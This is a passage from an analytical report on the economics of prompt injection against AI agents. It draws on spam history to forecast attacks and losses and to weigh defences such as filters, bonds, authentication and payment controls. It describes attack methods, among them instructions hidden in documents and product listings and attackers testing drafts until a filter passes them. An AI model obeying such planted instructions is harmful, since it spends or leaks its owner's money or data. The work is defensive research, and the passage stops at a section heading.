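Herley's 2012 paper explains why an attacker may prefer a message that most people would see through. Sending the first email of a Nigerian scam costs almost nothing, but each reply leads to days of correspondence. A scammer loses money on everyone who replies and then backs out. An absurd story about a West African fortune discourages those people from replying, so the scammer spends time only on the most gullible.

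In his model, pursuing a target costs C, a good target brings a net gain of G, and a share d of all targets are good. Pursuing everyone makes a profit only if

d > C ÷ (G + C)

If this condition fails, the attacker has to rank targets by how promising they look and stop partway down the list. As good targets become rarer, the attacker stops sooner and misses more of them. In one of Herley's examples, the gain is nine times the cost and the attacker ranks a good target above a bad one 90% of the time. When 10% of people are good targets, the attacker pursues 82% of those good targets. When only 1% are, the attacker pursues 34%, so the number of victims falls about 24-fold even though the number of good targets falls only tenfold.

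By the same calculation, if the share of agents with powers useful to attackers rises from 1% to 10%, the number of victims could rise much more than tenfold. This applies only to attacks that need work after the agent complies, such as sorting through stolen documents for something to sell.

An injection that makes an agent pay immediately needs no further work, so the attacker loses nothing when an agent refuses and has no reason to deter the less gullible ones. If such an attack looks crude, the more likely explanation is that a crude version was easy to write and good enough. A thief who has to sort through stolen documents, however, might deliberately use wording that only poorly protected agents obey, since their owners are less likely to notice what happens next. Forecasters therefore shouldn't treat crude wording as proof that attackers lack skill, or expect it to disappear as attackers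 gain experience.

### Three scenarios

The scenarios below run to December 2027 (one year ahead) and December 2029 (three years ahead). Where a cell has two values, they are in that order. All the values are assumptions.

| Input | Today | Slow | Middle | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active agents | 10 million | 20 million / 50 million | 50 million / 250 million | 100 million / 1 billion |
| Items each reads a day | 50 | 50 / 50 | 50 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
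| Unattended share | 20% | 20% / 20% | 20% / 20% | 20% / 50% |
| Profit-seeking injections per million items | 1 | 1 / 1 | 3 / 27 | 10 / 1,000 |
| Success rate per exposure | 0.1% | 0.05% / 0.01% | 0.05% / 0.02% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| Loss per success | $50 | $50 / $50 | $50 / $50 | $200 / $200 |
| Successful tailored attacks a year | 10 | 10 / 10 | 50 / 500 | 500 / 10,000 |

In the middle scenario, profit-seeking injections triple each year relative to what agents read, which is the top of the range suggested for all web injections. In the fast scenario, they increase tenfold each year. A billion agents is ambitious but has some basis. Сизов (2026) reports in *ШІ Muse вже має понад 10 мільйонів користувачів* that Zuckerberg said Meta was building the capacity to serve more than a billion people within a few years. The $200 loss in the fast scenario matches the average Muse purchase, which Osmonbekov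 puts at over $200, so a fraudulent order of that size would not stand out.

Tailored attacks have their own row because one can cost more than thousands of small thefts. The calculation assumes an average loss of $50,000 per successful attack, and even today's number of successes is a guess.

| Result (calculated here) | Today | Slow | Middle | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposures a year | 36,500 | 73,000 / 183,000 | 550,000 / 49 million | 7.3 million / 18 billion |
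| Losses from mass attacks | $1,800 | $1,800 / $900 | $14,000 / $490,000 | $1.5 million / $3.7 billion |
| Losses from tailored attacks | $500,000 | $500,000 / $500,000 | $2.5 million / $25 million | $25 million / $500 million |

In the slow scenario, losses from mass attacks fall by half even though exposures increase fivefold, because better models more than offset the growth in agents. Nearly all the remaining losses come from tailored attacks, so the total depends on how well companies protect the few agents that control valuable systems.

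In the middle scenario, attempts grow much faster than losses. Over three years, exposures increase about 1,350-fold. Success rates fall to a fifth of today's, so successes increase 270-fold, but each one still costs only $50. Total losses increase about 51-fold, mostly because of the rise in tailored attacks. Using the growth in exposures to estimate the growth in losses would overstate it by a factor of about 26.

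Losses could grow even more slowly if attackers reduce one another's profits. Herley argued in 2010 that mass attacks reduce the value of what they steal. If there are only enough people to launder money from 1,000 bank accounts, stealing the passwords to 10,000 accounts doesn't bring in ten times as much. The same shortage would limit any injection attack that needs a helper to move the money.

Losses in the fast scenario depend mainly on how common injections become. If injections reached only 27 per million items, as in the middle scenario, annual losses from mass attacks after three years would be about $99 million instead of $3.7 billion. The fast scenario also requires agents to spend money without approval and attackers to keep up with every improvement in the models. Total losses of $4.2 billion would be about 20 times what Rao and Reiley estimated spammers and their merchants grossed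 each year. Companies would probably restrict their agents before losses got that high, which is a reason to think this outcome unlikely.

A checkable forecast needs ranges that don't overlap. Each boundary between the ranges below is roughly the geometric mean of the scenarios on either side of it. The probabilities are judgements.

| Outcome | Slow | Middle | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit-seeking attempts, December 2027 | under 2 times today's (40%) | 2–6 times (45%) | over 6 times (15%) |
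| Profit-seeking attempts, December 2029 | under 5 times today's (35%) | 5–150 times (55%) | over 150 times (10%) |
| Losses during 2027 | under $1 million (50%) | $1–10 million (35%) | over $10 million (15%) |
| Losses during 2029 | under $5 million (40%) | $5–300 million (50%) | over $300 million (10%) |
| Tailored share of attempts, December 2029 | under 1% (50%) | 1–10% (40%) | over 10% (10%) |

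The rows need not all follow the same scenario. Attempts could follow the fast one while losses follow the slow one, and the spam record suggests this combination is quite likely if defences improve. The share of attacks that are tailored is the simplest measure of sophistication, but it misses improvements in templates. A forecaster could also record how many attacks disguise their wording and whether they work on current models.

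### Signs to watch

Attack services for rent are the clearest sign of a growing trade, and the first have appeared. Proofpoint, an email security company, found tools for indirect injection advertised on criminal forums, though it calls them experimental. Subscriptions start at about $150 a month, according to *Proofpoint flags underground AI prompt injection tools* (Tarre, 2026). Cybersecurity Dive reports that the tools hide prompts in PDFs, emails, web pages and calendar invitations.

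In the reference case, a customer would need about 3,060 exposures a month to cover a $150 subscription. That is slightly more than this report's middle estimate for all profit-seeking exposures worldwide. Either customers expect much higher payoffs, or sellers profit from would-be criminals rather than from victims. Repeat customers and complaints about late updates would be better evidence that the product works than an advertisement.

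A falling price would support the faster scenarios if sales were also growing. CAPTCHA solving became cheap because many services competed for real customers, but a seller might also cut the price because nobody wants the tool.

Google's scan found little sign that attackers were reusing published attacks up to February 2026. Such reuse would show that criminals were turning research into a business. If they start using new methods within weeks of publication, they are probably following the research and testing it routinely. Help Net Security notes that neither Google nor Forcepoint had found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign by April 2026.

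Changes to the agents may be the earliest warning sign. The faster scenarios become more likely if OpenAI lets Dots make purchases without approval, or if an agent's email address accepts messages from strangers by default. Spending limits are also worth watching, since Meta had to ask the payment company Stripe to raise Muse's credit limits in its first week because people were buying more than expected.

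Exposure could also fall if agents browse the web less. Meta is working with Shopify and Walmart on a standard that would let personal agents deal directly with businesses' agents. Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, expects agents to stop using websites the way people do, though she admits adoption will be uneven. An agent that buys from a verified shop without searching the web won't encounter a planted page, but a hijacked shop could reach many agents at once.

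### Scoring the forecast

The forecaster should decide how to count attempts and losses before any results come in. Measuring attempts means choosing a list of websites now, searching it the same way each December, and counting sites rather than pages. For losses, the best evidence would be payments to attackers' wallets and banks' records of disputed purchases made by AI agents. If nobody publishes such figures, the loss forecast should stay unscored, because a newspaper's estimate would be no better than the forecast.

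A common way to score probabilities is the Brier score. For each possible outcome, the forecaster subtracts 1 from the probability if the outcome happened and 0 if it didn't, then squares the result. The score is the sum of the squares, and lower is better. If attempts in December 2027 are between two and six times today's, the forecast above scores

0.40² + (0.45 − 1)² + 0.15² = 0.485

Giving each outcome a one-third chance would score 0.667, so the forecast would have done somewhat better than a uniform guess. If attempts increased more than sixfold, the forecast would score 1.085, which is much worse. One result isn't enough to tell skill from luck, which is a reason to forecast several quantities and score each one.

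Mislabelled injections are a common source of error. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that Alibaba Cloud sent visiting agents prompts asking for local data and their operating instructions. The company called this an anti-abuse measure and said it would stop. A scan that labelled injections by what they ask for would record this as attempted data theft. The agents' owners might well agree with that label, but the incident isn't evidence of a growing criminal trade.

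*Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports that a large collection of test attacks may consist mostly of versions of one attack, and that training agents on more attacks left them easier to hijack. A forecaster who counted every version as a separate attack would overestimate both the variety of attacks and the protection gained by training on them.

Counting a loss requires evidence that a victim's agent sent real money. The OECD database's entry on the fake licence scam lacks that evidence, because Zscaler reported payments by agents only in its own sandbox.

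Forecasters can make a similar mistake with adoption figures. Treating all 10 million Muse accounts as daily users would quadruple Muse's estimated exposures, before accounting for what those agents can do without permission.

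## Making it dearer to reach and fool an agent

In the reference case, an attacker pays a tenth of a cent for each exposure and gets back 5 cents on average. Before the agent acts, defenders can remove that profit by raising the cost fiftyfold, to 5 cents, or by cutting the success rate from one in 1,000 to one in 50,000. To do this, they can charge for access, check who sent the content, screen the text, and train the model to ignore whatever gets through.

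### Puzzles as postage

*Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail* (Dwork and Naor, 1992) contains the oldest plan for charging email senders, which uses computing time instead of money. For every message, the sender's computer has to solve a puzzle that might take 10 seconds to solve and a hundredth of a second to check. The puzzle depends on the text, the time and the recipient's address, so a sender can't reuse an answer for another person. Someone writing to a friend would hardly notice the delay, but a bulk sender could send only 8,640 messages a day from each machine (calculated here). Recipients could exempt regular correspondents, and senders of wanted bulk mail could pay a central authority for a shortcut.

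*“Proof-of-Work” Proves Not to Work* (Laurie and Clayton, 2004) calculated in two ways how hard the puzzle would have to be. One used the spammer's budget. A computer cost about $1 a day to own, power and connect, and a spammer would want another $1 a day for labour. Spam had once sold for as much as 0.1 cents per email, and at that price a spammer could cover the $2 by sending 2,000 emails a day. To limit each machine to that number, the puzzle would have to take 43 seconds per email.

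The other calculation assumed that spammers had hijacked a million computers. To reduce spam to 1% of legitimate email, the puzzle for each email would have to take 346 seconds to solve, which would limit each hijacked computer to 250 emails a day.

The average computer sent only about 60 emails a day, leaving out mailing lists, so both limits look generous. But some honest people send far more than average, and spammers would choose machines that solve puzzles quickly. In one day's records from about 50,000 customers of a British internet provider, between 0.62% and 1.56% would have hit the limits. Measured by the hour, the share rose to between 5% and 13%, because many people switch on a computer just before they send their mail, while a spammer's machines can solve puzzles all night. (These are the corrected figures. Laurie and Clayton's first version contained an arithmetic error and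 had a limit of 1,750 emails instead of 2,000.)

The Storm data, which came four years later, weaken the half of this argument that concerns purchased machines. Laurie and Clayton assumed about one sale for every 33,000 emails, but Storm made one for every 12.4 million. At Storm's income of about $4 per million emails, a spammer would have had to send about 250,000 a day from a purchased machine to cover its $1 cost. A puzzle that took a third of a second per email would have prevented that without honest senders noticing (calculated here). But it would not have stopped spammers who used stolen machines. A million of them could have sent all the spam of June 2004 at 47,000 emails each. CircleID reports that Dwork herself agreed that hijacked machines made the scheme unusable.

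Later proposals tried to spare honest senders. Debin Liu (2007), in *The Economics of Proof-of-Work*, suggested hard puzzles for newcomers and anyone recently caught spamming, and easy ones for everybody else. About 30% of email came from addresses that receivers had never seen before, and over 95% of that email was malicious, so honest email from new addresses made up less than 1.5% of all email (calculated here). A hijacked computer with a good record would still get easy puzzles until someone noticed. Gardner-Stephen, in *Escalating The War On SPAM Through Practical PoW Exchange*, would have demanded puzzles only for email that a filter already suspected. The filter's mistakes would then do less harm, because a wrongly suspected sender would lose some computing time instead of the message.

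Adam Back, who invented hashcash, the best-known puzzle system, pointed to a scheme that required a puzzle only when a sender first wrote to a stranger. Laurie (2004), in *Proof-of-work analysis*, accepted that this might well change the calculations but said it would bring "lots of complications". None of these schemes became a normal part of email.

An agent could require any stranger who writes to it to solve a puzzle first, but the puzzle would have to be absurdly long to deter an attacker. At $1 per machine per day, a 43-second puzzle costs a twentieth of a cent, which would cut the attacker's profit in the reference case from 4.9 cents per exposure to 4.85. Eliminating the profit would take a puzzle of about 70 minutes. For a comment that ten agents read, it would take nearly 12 hours, because the attacker solves one puzzle to reach all ten (all calculated here). An attacker using a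 stolen computer would pay little even for those puzzles. Requiring computing time was a plausible defence only against an attack that earned a few millionths of a dollar per message.

### Stamps and bonds

Charging senders money avoids the problem of stolen computing time, but a stamp adds a charge to welcome messages as well as unwelcome ones. *An Economic Solution to the Spam Problem* (Loder, Van Alstyne and Wash, 2004) proposed a refundable deposit, later called an attention bond. The recipient sets the amount, and strangers, but not known contacts, must deposit it before their messages are delivered. After reading a message, the recipient either returns the deposit or keeps it.

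The expected cost to the sender is the bond multiplied by the chance of losing it. If recipients kept every bond that came with an attack, a 5-cent bond would make the reference case unprofitable. An honest stranger who lost the bond one time in 50 would pay an average of a tenth of a cent per message (calculated here).

In *An Economic Response to Unsolicited Communication* (2006), Loder and colleagues argue that bonds can sometimes do better than a filter that costs nothing and never makes a mistake. Such a filter blocks any message the recipient would rather not read, even if it matters a great deal to the sender, whereas a bond lets that sender compensate the recipient for the bother. They acknowledge that recipients may overstate their dislike of a message to keep the money. They also cite an experiment in which charging postage made senders more selective, but recipients didn't treat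 the postage as a sign that a message was worth reading.

Rao and Reiley object that bonds would reward account theft, because a spammer who breaks into someone's account can post bonds with the owner's money. One can infer from their objection that the spammer could also write from the stolen account to their own address and keep the bond.

In *Attention Bonds* (2008), on the blog Internet and e-mail policy and practice, John Levine describes several practical problems with attaching bonds to email. Fraudsters could set up fake banks to issue worthless bonds, or trick people into writing to them and pocket the deposits. If one email in a hundred carried a bond, the system would have to handle about a thousand times as many payments as PayPal did then. A $2 bond would be trivial for Levine but a large part of a week's spare money for someone in a cybercafe in Ghana, who might not have a bank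 account.

Agents make some of this worse. If no person reads the agent's mail, the agent has to decide whether to return the bond, and an injection that fools the agent can presumably get the bond back too. Someone else, such as the mail provider, would have to make that decision. An attacker could also plant instructions telling agents to email an address the attacker controls, then collect a bond from every agent that obeyed, even if the agent had no payment tool.

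The payment systems that exist for agents in 2026 charge whoever reads a page. In July 2025 Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, opened a trial that lets sites charge AI crawlers for access, as Crawlbase describes. These charges don't change the cost of planting an injection. If agents routinely paid for pages, an attacker could even earn a little money when agents read the attacker's page.

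### Checking who sent an email

Mail providers had much more success with sender authentication, which checks that an email comes from the domain in its address. In one method, SPF, the domain's owner publishes a list of the servers that may send its mail, and the receiving provider checks the sending server against that list. Other methods attach a digital signature or tell the provider what to do when a check fails.

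Authentication makes reputation possible, because a provider that knows who sent a message can count it against them later. It doesn't show that the sender is honest, since a spammer can register a new domain and set it up correctly. Reputation stopped a great deal of spam. According to Rao and Reiley, blacklists rejected about 80% of the mail that reached Yahoo in 2011, before any filtering of the text.

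In 2024, Gmail began requiring anyone who sends to more than 5,000 Gmail addresses a day to authenticate the messages, make it easy to unsubscribe, and keep the rate of spam complaints below a limit (TechRadar's *Gmail might finally stop filling your inbox with spam now*). Google first returned temporary errors for a small portion of the mail that broke these rules, then gradually began rejecting such mail in April (TechRadar's *Gmail is getting tough on spam*). tech360.tv reports that by October Gmail users were getting 65% fewer unauthenticated messages, a fall of 265 billion in 2024. That is about two fewer a week for each of Gmail's 2.5 billion users (calculated here).

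Part of that fall must come from honest companies setting up authentication, so it doesn't measure spam. Google's *Email scams surge over the holiday* gives a more relevant figure, a 35% drop in user-reported scams in late 2024 from a year earlier. Google credits several new security features for the drop, and nobody has separated out the effect of the sender rules. The rules also caused honest senders some trouble. In a survey by the email company Mailgun, 36.9% of senders didn't know about them.

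If a blacklist rejects 80% of messages, an attacker must send five to deliver one. This raises the cost per exposure in the reference case from 0.1 to 0.5 cents, and the attacker still makes 4.5 cents on each exposure (calculated here). A spammer with Storm's margins could not have absorbed another fivefold increase in cost.

Blocking by reputation hurts attackers more when a new identity is expensive. In the reference case, an attacker who has to buy a new $10 domain profits only if it reaches about 200 agents before defenders block it. An attacker who posts from a one-cent account needs to reach only one agent on average (calculated here), so closing accounts quickly isn't enough. Sites and agents would also have to make new accounts less useful, for example by ignoring their posts for the first month, which would burden honest newcomers. Loder and colleagues cite work by Friedman and Resnick,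 who showed that newcomers have to "pay their dues" wherever new identities are free.

### Identity on the web and between agents

Search engines demote or remove some sites, and security companies keep lists of dangerous web addresses. These are the closest equivalents to a blacklist for web pages, but they apply to the site rather than to the person who wrote a particular paragraph. A comment on a well-known forum therefore benefits from the forum's reputation, much as spam from a free webmail account once benefited from the provider's.

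The identity system that has spread fastest among agents, Web Bot Auth, works in the opposite direction, letting an agent sign its requests so that a website can tell which company's agent is visiting. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) sets out the protocol. In September it was a working-group draft at the IETF, which writes internet standards, but *Verify an AI Agent* reports that Cloudflare, Anthropic and OpenAI already use it in production.

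Web Bot Auth protects websites from impostors, but it doesn't protect agents from malicious websites. It might even help attackers, because a site could show the injection only to visitors that sign their requests as agents and show everyone else a harmless page.

The same signatures could help when one agent writes to another, because the receiving agent could refuse unsigned messages and keep a record for each sender. But Prosopo's *Web Bot Auth* (2026) stresses that a signature proves identity, not intent. A hijacked agent's signatures are as valid as any other agent's. And many of the agents that Cloudflare calls "signed agents" act for individual users of a shared service, so blocking the service's key because of one bad customer would block all the others too.

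For tool providers, the equivalent would be a directory that checks who publishes each tool and removes the bad ones, as phone app stores do. This would stop a criminal from offering a malicious calendar tool under a bank's name, but a legitimate email tool could still deliver a stranger's prompt injection, because a tool's good reputation doesn't make the text it carries safe.

### Screening what an agent reads

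Content from a trusted source can still carry an injection, so most vendors also examine the text. Gavish describes several layers in Google Workspace, which differ in how quickly staff can change them. Fixed rules, such as removing suspicious links or blocking a known phrase, need only a change of settings. Classifiers trained to recognise injections need new examples and retraining. For filters built on a language model, engineers rewrite the instructions until the filter does well on the new attacks. Retraining Gemini itself takes longest. Google then measures the effect of each improvement by attacking apps such as Gmail and Docs with and without it.

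In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Zhuowen Liu (2026) measured how well 15 detectors of this kind work on the material agents actually read. Liu ran the correct tool calls for hundreds of simulated tasks without a model to collect outputs known to be harmless, then repeated the calls with attacks planted in the data. Each detector gives the text a score, and the operator chooses the score at which the software blocks it. The detection rates below use a threshold that falsely flags 1% of harmless texts. The column for stopped tasks uses each detector's normal setting.

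| Detector | Harmless AgentDojo tasks stopped | Injections caught, AgentDojo | Injections caught, τ-bench | Injections caught, BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 0% | 82.2% | 100% | 37.7% |
| Wolf Defender | 3.1% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 2.1% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Prismor | 17.5% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| PIGuard | 59.8% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |

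AgentDojo and τ-bench simulate agents at work, while BIPIA plants attacks in emails, tables and code. PIGuard did excellently on BIPIA because its training data included 1,116 BIPIA examples. On AgentDojo, it caught almost nothing at the strict setting, and at its normal setting it gave the harmless message "Password updated." the highest possible injection score. A company that chose a detector by its BIPIA score would have picked one of the worst for its agents.

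False alarms hurt honest authors and users. Even a 1% rate is high when real attacks are rare. If one page in a million carries a profit-seeking injection, a detector with that rate raises about 10,000 false alarms for every such injection it meets (calculated here), so no company could have people check them all. *WARD* (2026) reports a rate of about 0.25% for its own guard models on web tasks, against 7% to 13% for two earlier ones. At 0.25%, a detector would still raise about 2,500 false alarms per injection.

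Filters can further protect a model that already resists attacks. An attacker with 100 tries in each test environment succeeded 8.0% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 alone, 7.6% with the older safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones (Anthropic). A reduction of that size would cut the attacker's revenue in the reference case from 5 cents per exposure to 0.9 cents, still nearly nine times the cost. A filter would have to stop 98% of the attacks that now work to remove the profit by itself (both calculated here).

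### When attackers can test the filter

All of these numbers are based on the assumption that the attacker can't find out in advance what the filter will block. Suppose a filter catches 82% of injections, about as many as the best detector caught on AgentDojo. An attacker who sends untested text loses 82% of the revenue, but one who can test drafts needs about six to find one that passes. At $1 a test, that costs about $6, or 0.03 cents per exposure over 20,000 exposures. Revenue then returns to 5 cents per exposure (calculated here, assuming that the filter treats every copy alike and that a passing draft works as well as any other).

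Defences have failed in the same way in experiments. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) tested two simple defences, one that marks text with special symbols and one that repeats the user's request after the outside content. Standard attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time. When a program revised the attacks after each failure, the success rate rose above 95% against both defences.

Limiting the number of tries helps. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the strongest defences relying on the model failed after 247 to 277 rounds. A vendor who suspended the attacker's account after 200 rounds would have stopped the attack before those defences failed. The user typed these attacks directly, so the exact numbers may not carry over to planted text.

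How much a vendor reveals matters, as does the number of tries an attacker gets. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, a swarm of cooperating AI agents got a partial score for making the target call the right tool with the wrong details, so the score showed when an attack was close to working. A real service can decline without explaining why, and it can watch for accounts that submit many near-copies of one text.

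These limits work only if the vendor keeps the filter private. Attackers can download several of the detectors in Liu's study and test against them as often as they like. They can also practise on an open model and hope that the attack transfers. A company that uses a public detector should assume that careful attackers have already tested against it.

Frequent updates can make up for some of this, because each one may force the attacker to start again. Loder and colleagues write that internet providers reported spammers responding to a change in filtering in as little as two hours, so updates hurt attackers only if a new attack is expensive to find. If finding one costs $1,000, an attacker in the reference case would need nearly seven months to recover the money at today's estimated rate of exposure, so a monthly update is easily fast enough. In the middle scenario for 2029, one attacker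 responsible for all the exposures would recover the $1,000 in about 20 hours, and one responsible for a tenth of them would take just over a week (calculated here).

### Training the model to resist

Injections that pass every filter still have to fool the model. Training the model to resist them lowers their success rate for every user at once, and it doesn't affect honest authors unless it also makes the model ignore legitimate requests in an email or on a form. The success rate after 15 tries fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5, which would cut the attacker's revenue in the reference case to 1.8 cents per exposure (calculated here).

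Some of this resistance may be narrower than it looks. The swarm researchers at Google DeepMind gave their attackers harmless goals, such as getting an agent that was booking a tutor to record someone's vital signs. Models that had done well on public tests often complied. A model can refuse to send passwords to a stranger because it recognises theft, but still follow a planted instruction that looks innocent. That is worrying for an economic forecast because an instruction to buy a $3 software licence also looks innocent.

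In the same experiments, every target became easier to fool as the attacking model became more capable, so a model that isn't updated becomes more vulnerable as attackers' models improve. Open-weight models such as Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 showed "remarkably low resistance", though they do well on ordinary tests of ability. A company that switches to one of these models to save money may raise the attacker's success rate without noticing.

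Partial defences can together make an attack unprofitable. In the reference case, the attacker would lose money if a blacklist made each exposure cost five times as much, a filter as good as Anthropic's improved one were added, and the model improved as much as Opus 5 did over Opus 4.8. Revenue would fall to 0.3 cents per exposure and the cost would rise to 0.5 cents, although none of the three defences would be enough alone (calculated here). This assumes that the layers fail independently. If the filter is a language model with the same weaknesses as the agent, an injection that fools one will often fool the other.

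Willison's complaint that a 99% filter is nearly worthless applies to attackers who stand to gain much more from each success. Against the same three defences, an injection that brings in $50,000 when it succeeds is worth an average of about $3.20 per exposure, which is more than 100 times the 3 cents that automatic tailoring costs (calculated here).

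## Shrinking what a successful attack is worth

The attacker in the reference case expects $50 from each success and would break even at $1. Defenders can lower the payoff towards $1, even when an agent obeys a planted instruction, by limiting what the agent can hand over or by making the money hard to collect. The best evidence for the second approach comes from spam, where researchers found that the advertised shops depended on a few banks.

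### Following the money to the bank

In *Click Trajectories*, Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues traced spam advertisements to the sellers' banks. From August to October 2010 they gathered nearly a billion links from spam. Their software visited the websites behind 98% of these links and grouped pages that looked alike, which let the researchers tie shops selling medicines, replica watches and pirated software to 45 affiliate programmes. They then placed orders, using a new prepaid Visa card for each one. The card issuer gave them the transaction records, which identified the merchant's bank.

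The researchers attempted 120 purchases, and 76 got as far as a bank's authorisation, through only 13 banks (the paper's list has 14). Three banks handled payments for more than 95% of the spam-advertised goods, and one of them, Azerigazbank in Azerbaijan, handled over 60%. These are shares of spam volume, not of money. To calculate them, the researchers assumed that every shop in a programme used the same bank, which held in the test purchases with two exceptions.

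Other parts of the business were less concentrated and much easier to replace.

| What the spammer needs | Share of the largest provider | Replacing it |
|---|---|---|
| Domain name | almost 40% | often under $1 each in bulk |
| Web server | just over 10% | available on demand at low cost |
| Merchant's bank | over 60% | several days or weeks of checks |

The researchers found no payment company willing to open an account for such a merchant in under five days. When they repeated their purchases over the next four months, many programmes had changed banks, but only one bank was new to the list.

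Levchenko and colleagues proposed that American card issuers refuse certain online payments to banks on a blacklist. Defenders could use a few test purchases to update the list more quickly and cheaply than a merchant could open a new account, an advantage that attackers usually have.

### What happened when brand owners complained

Visa tightened its rules in June 2011, and from that November drug and software companies made test purchases to identify merchants' accounts and complain about them. The merchant's bank then had to act or face growing fines. *Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012) followed 40 programmes over two years, through 429 successful orders and about 170 complaints.

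An account named in a complaint nearly always disappeared within 30 days. The researchers then placed further orders to see what the programme did next, and compared the results with those for accounts that fell out of use without a complaint.

| What the programme did next | No complaint (185 accounts) | Complaint (48 accounts) |
|---|---|---|
| Used another account at the same bank | 67 (36%) | 5 (10%) |
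| Used an account at a different bank | 84 (45%) | 33 (69%) |
| Completed no more of the researchers' orders | 34 (18%) | 10 (21%) |

Complaints mostly forced programmes to change banks. They did not clearly put pharmacies out of business, since only 4 of the 32 pharmacy accounts with a complaint had no successor. Among pirated software accounts, 6 of 16 with a complaint had no successor, compared with 8 of 44 without a complaint. This difference suggests that complaints may have shut down some software programmes, but it could be chance.

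Posts on the affiliates' forums suggest a stronger effect. One member announced that every affiliate programme for pirated software had closed. One software company had pursued every account it could find, including those selling other companies' products, and Stefan Savage told Krebs on Security (2012) that this "all but shut down" the trade in pirated software. Complaints against the pharmacies were less thorough, and the pharmacies had more money to adapt with.

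Moving to a new bank was expensive even for a programme that could find one. Banks that accept risky merchants commonly hold back 10% of revenue for 90 to 180 days to cover disputes, and a merchant who loses the account can lose that money too. Savage put the pharmacies' net revenue at 10% to 20% of gross, so a lost holdback would equal six weeks' to six months' profit (calculated here). The manager of one pharmacy programme also described fines of $25,000 for every website that sold certain branded drugs. By comparison, a test purchase cost the defender a few tens of dollars.

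The merchants adapted by trying to spot the test buyers. Some telephoned new customers or demanded a scan of their identity card, which also drove away real customers. An affiliate of one programme complained that only about 10% of orders were going through. Others stopped selling the complaining company's products, or replaced Viagra with its generic equivalent. In 2010 close to 90% of pharmacy payments carried the correct category code, but by the last two months of the study nearly 70% carried a false one, such as cosmetics or groceries. One software seller took payments through the account of a car-hire firm in Spain. In *Bullet-Proof Credit Card Processing*, McCoy later described rogue payment processors that shared blacklists of suspected test buyers.

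Few merchants managed without cards. According to Savage, sales fell by about 90% when a programme lost Visa and offered bank transfers, Western Union or Bitcoin instead, because American customers wouldn't use them. He named ransomware as an exception, since frightened victims will learn an unfamiliar way to pay.

### Where an injection attacker gets paid

An agent doesn't share the spam customers' reluctance and can pay by any method its software supports, so targeting card payments may work less well against prompt injection than it did against spam. The fake Python licence that Zscaler found, for example, could be bought through a Stripe card checkout or with about 0.0012 ether, a cryptocurrency.

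The old remedy can still be used against card payments. A defender can let a test agent pay the $3, see which account receives it, and ask Stripe to close the account. It is less clear who would do this. Complaints about counterfeit goods had to come from the brand owner, and a licence for an invented Python module infringes no brand. The victims have lost $3 each and may never notice. BuzzFeed News' *Two-Card Monte* argues that Mastercard and Visa rarely shut down merchants who cheat consumers, so the networks' response to large brand owners may be a poor guide to how they would treat these victims.

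Cryptocurrency payments are harder to block. PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce* describes an extension that lets agents pay from crypto wallets through x402, a standard developed with the exchange Coinbase. A thief who wants ordinary money eventually needs an exchange or a private buyer, and an exchange can refuse coins traced to a reported wallet. But the thief can look for a less careful exchange or spend the coins. Thieves are therefore probably harder to stop at exchanges than spammers were at the three banks.

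Vendors that run agents for customers may be better placed than the agents' owners to detect small fraudulent payments. Suppose 200 agents from one vendor each pay $3 to an account that none of them has paid before. Each owner sees only a trivial charge, but the vendor can see all 200. If a person at the vendor spends $1 worth of time checking that account after the first few payments, the check costs half a cent per agent (calculated here). This works only if the vendor handles the payments or receives a record of them, and a company running an open-source agent on its own machines has no vendor to do the check.

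Payment companies could do the same across several vendors. In June, Mastercard (2026) launched a system for payments between machines with the support of more than 30 companies, including Stripe, Adyen and the crypto exchanges Coinbase and OKX. If most payments by agents end up passing through firms like these, a few of the firms could cut off a scam quickly.

### What the payment standards can prove

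Several groups are writing rules for purchases by agents. The best known set is Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), in which the user digitally signs a series of "mandates". One records what the user wants, another fixes the contents and price of the basket, and a third authorises the payment. Kaushik, chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, which writes login standards, says the final authorisation covers one specific amount and one finished checkout. Changing the price or the goods after that would break the signature.

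PPC Land (2026) reports that Google gave AP2 to the FIDO Alliance in April 2026, and that Mastercard contributed Verifiable Intent, its own record of what a cardholder authorised. At the same time, Google released a new version of AP2 that lets an agent buy with no human present, under rules the user sets in advance. For example, the agent can buy concert tickets when they go on sale.

A signed mandate can stop an agent with a grocery budget from sending $5,000 to a stranger, but it can't show whether a planted instruction influenced which groceries the agent chose. In *Whispers of Wealth*, Debi, Zhu and Gupta (2026) built an AP2 shopping agent on Gemini 2.5 Flash and asked it for outdoor basketball shoes. When they hid an instruction in one product's description, the agent ranked that product first in all ten trials, and every signature remained valid. In six of the trials, the choice plainly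 contradicted the user's request. The test was small, the model is old, and the researchers measured rankings, not purchases, so a user could still have rejected the shoes.

The instruction and the payment may also be weeks apart. *A Decision-Centered Reference Architecture for Trustworthy Agentic Commerce* (2026) argues that software should recheck a mandate against current conditions at the moment of payment, instead of treating an old signature as final permission.

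Spending limits are harder to enforce when they cover several purchases. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments* gives the example of an agent allowed to spend $300 a month on groceries. Each purchase can look valid even when the total exceeds the limit. In 2026, EMVCo, which writes technical standards for card payments, published a draft for a shared record that merchants and banks could check to see how much of a budget was left.

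EMVCo warns that the number of competing standards could fragment the market. The Straits Times (2026) reports on a separate plan for identifying agents, drawn up by Visa, Mastercard and the payments company Ant International, and *Rain, Visa, Mastercard form agentic AI standards group* (Adams, 2026) describes another group of about two dozen firms. An attacker needs only one payment method that the agent can use but the standards don't cover.

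### Limits inside the agent

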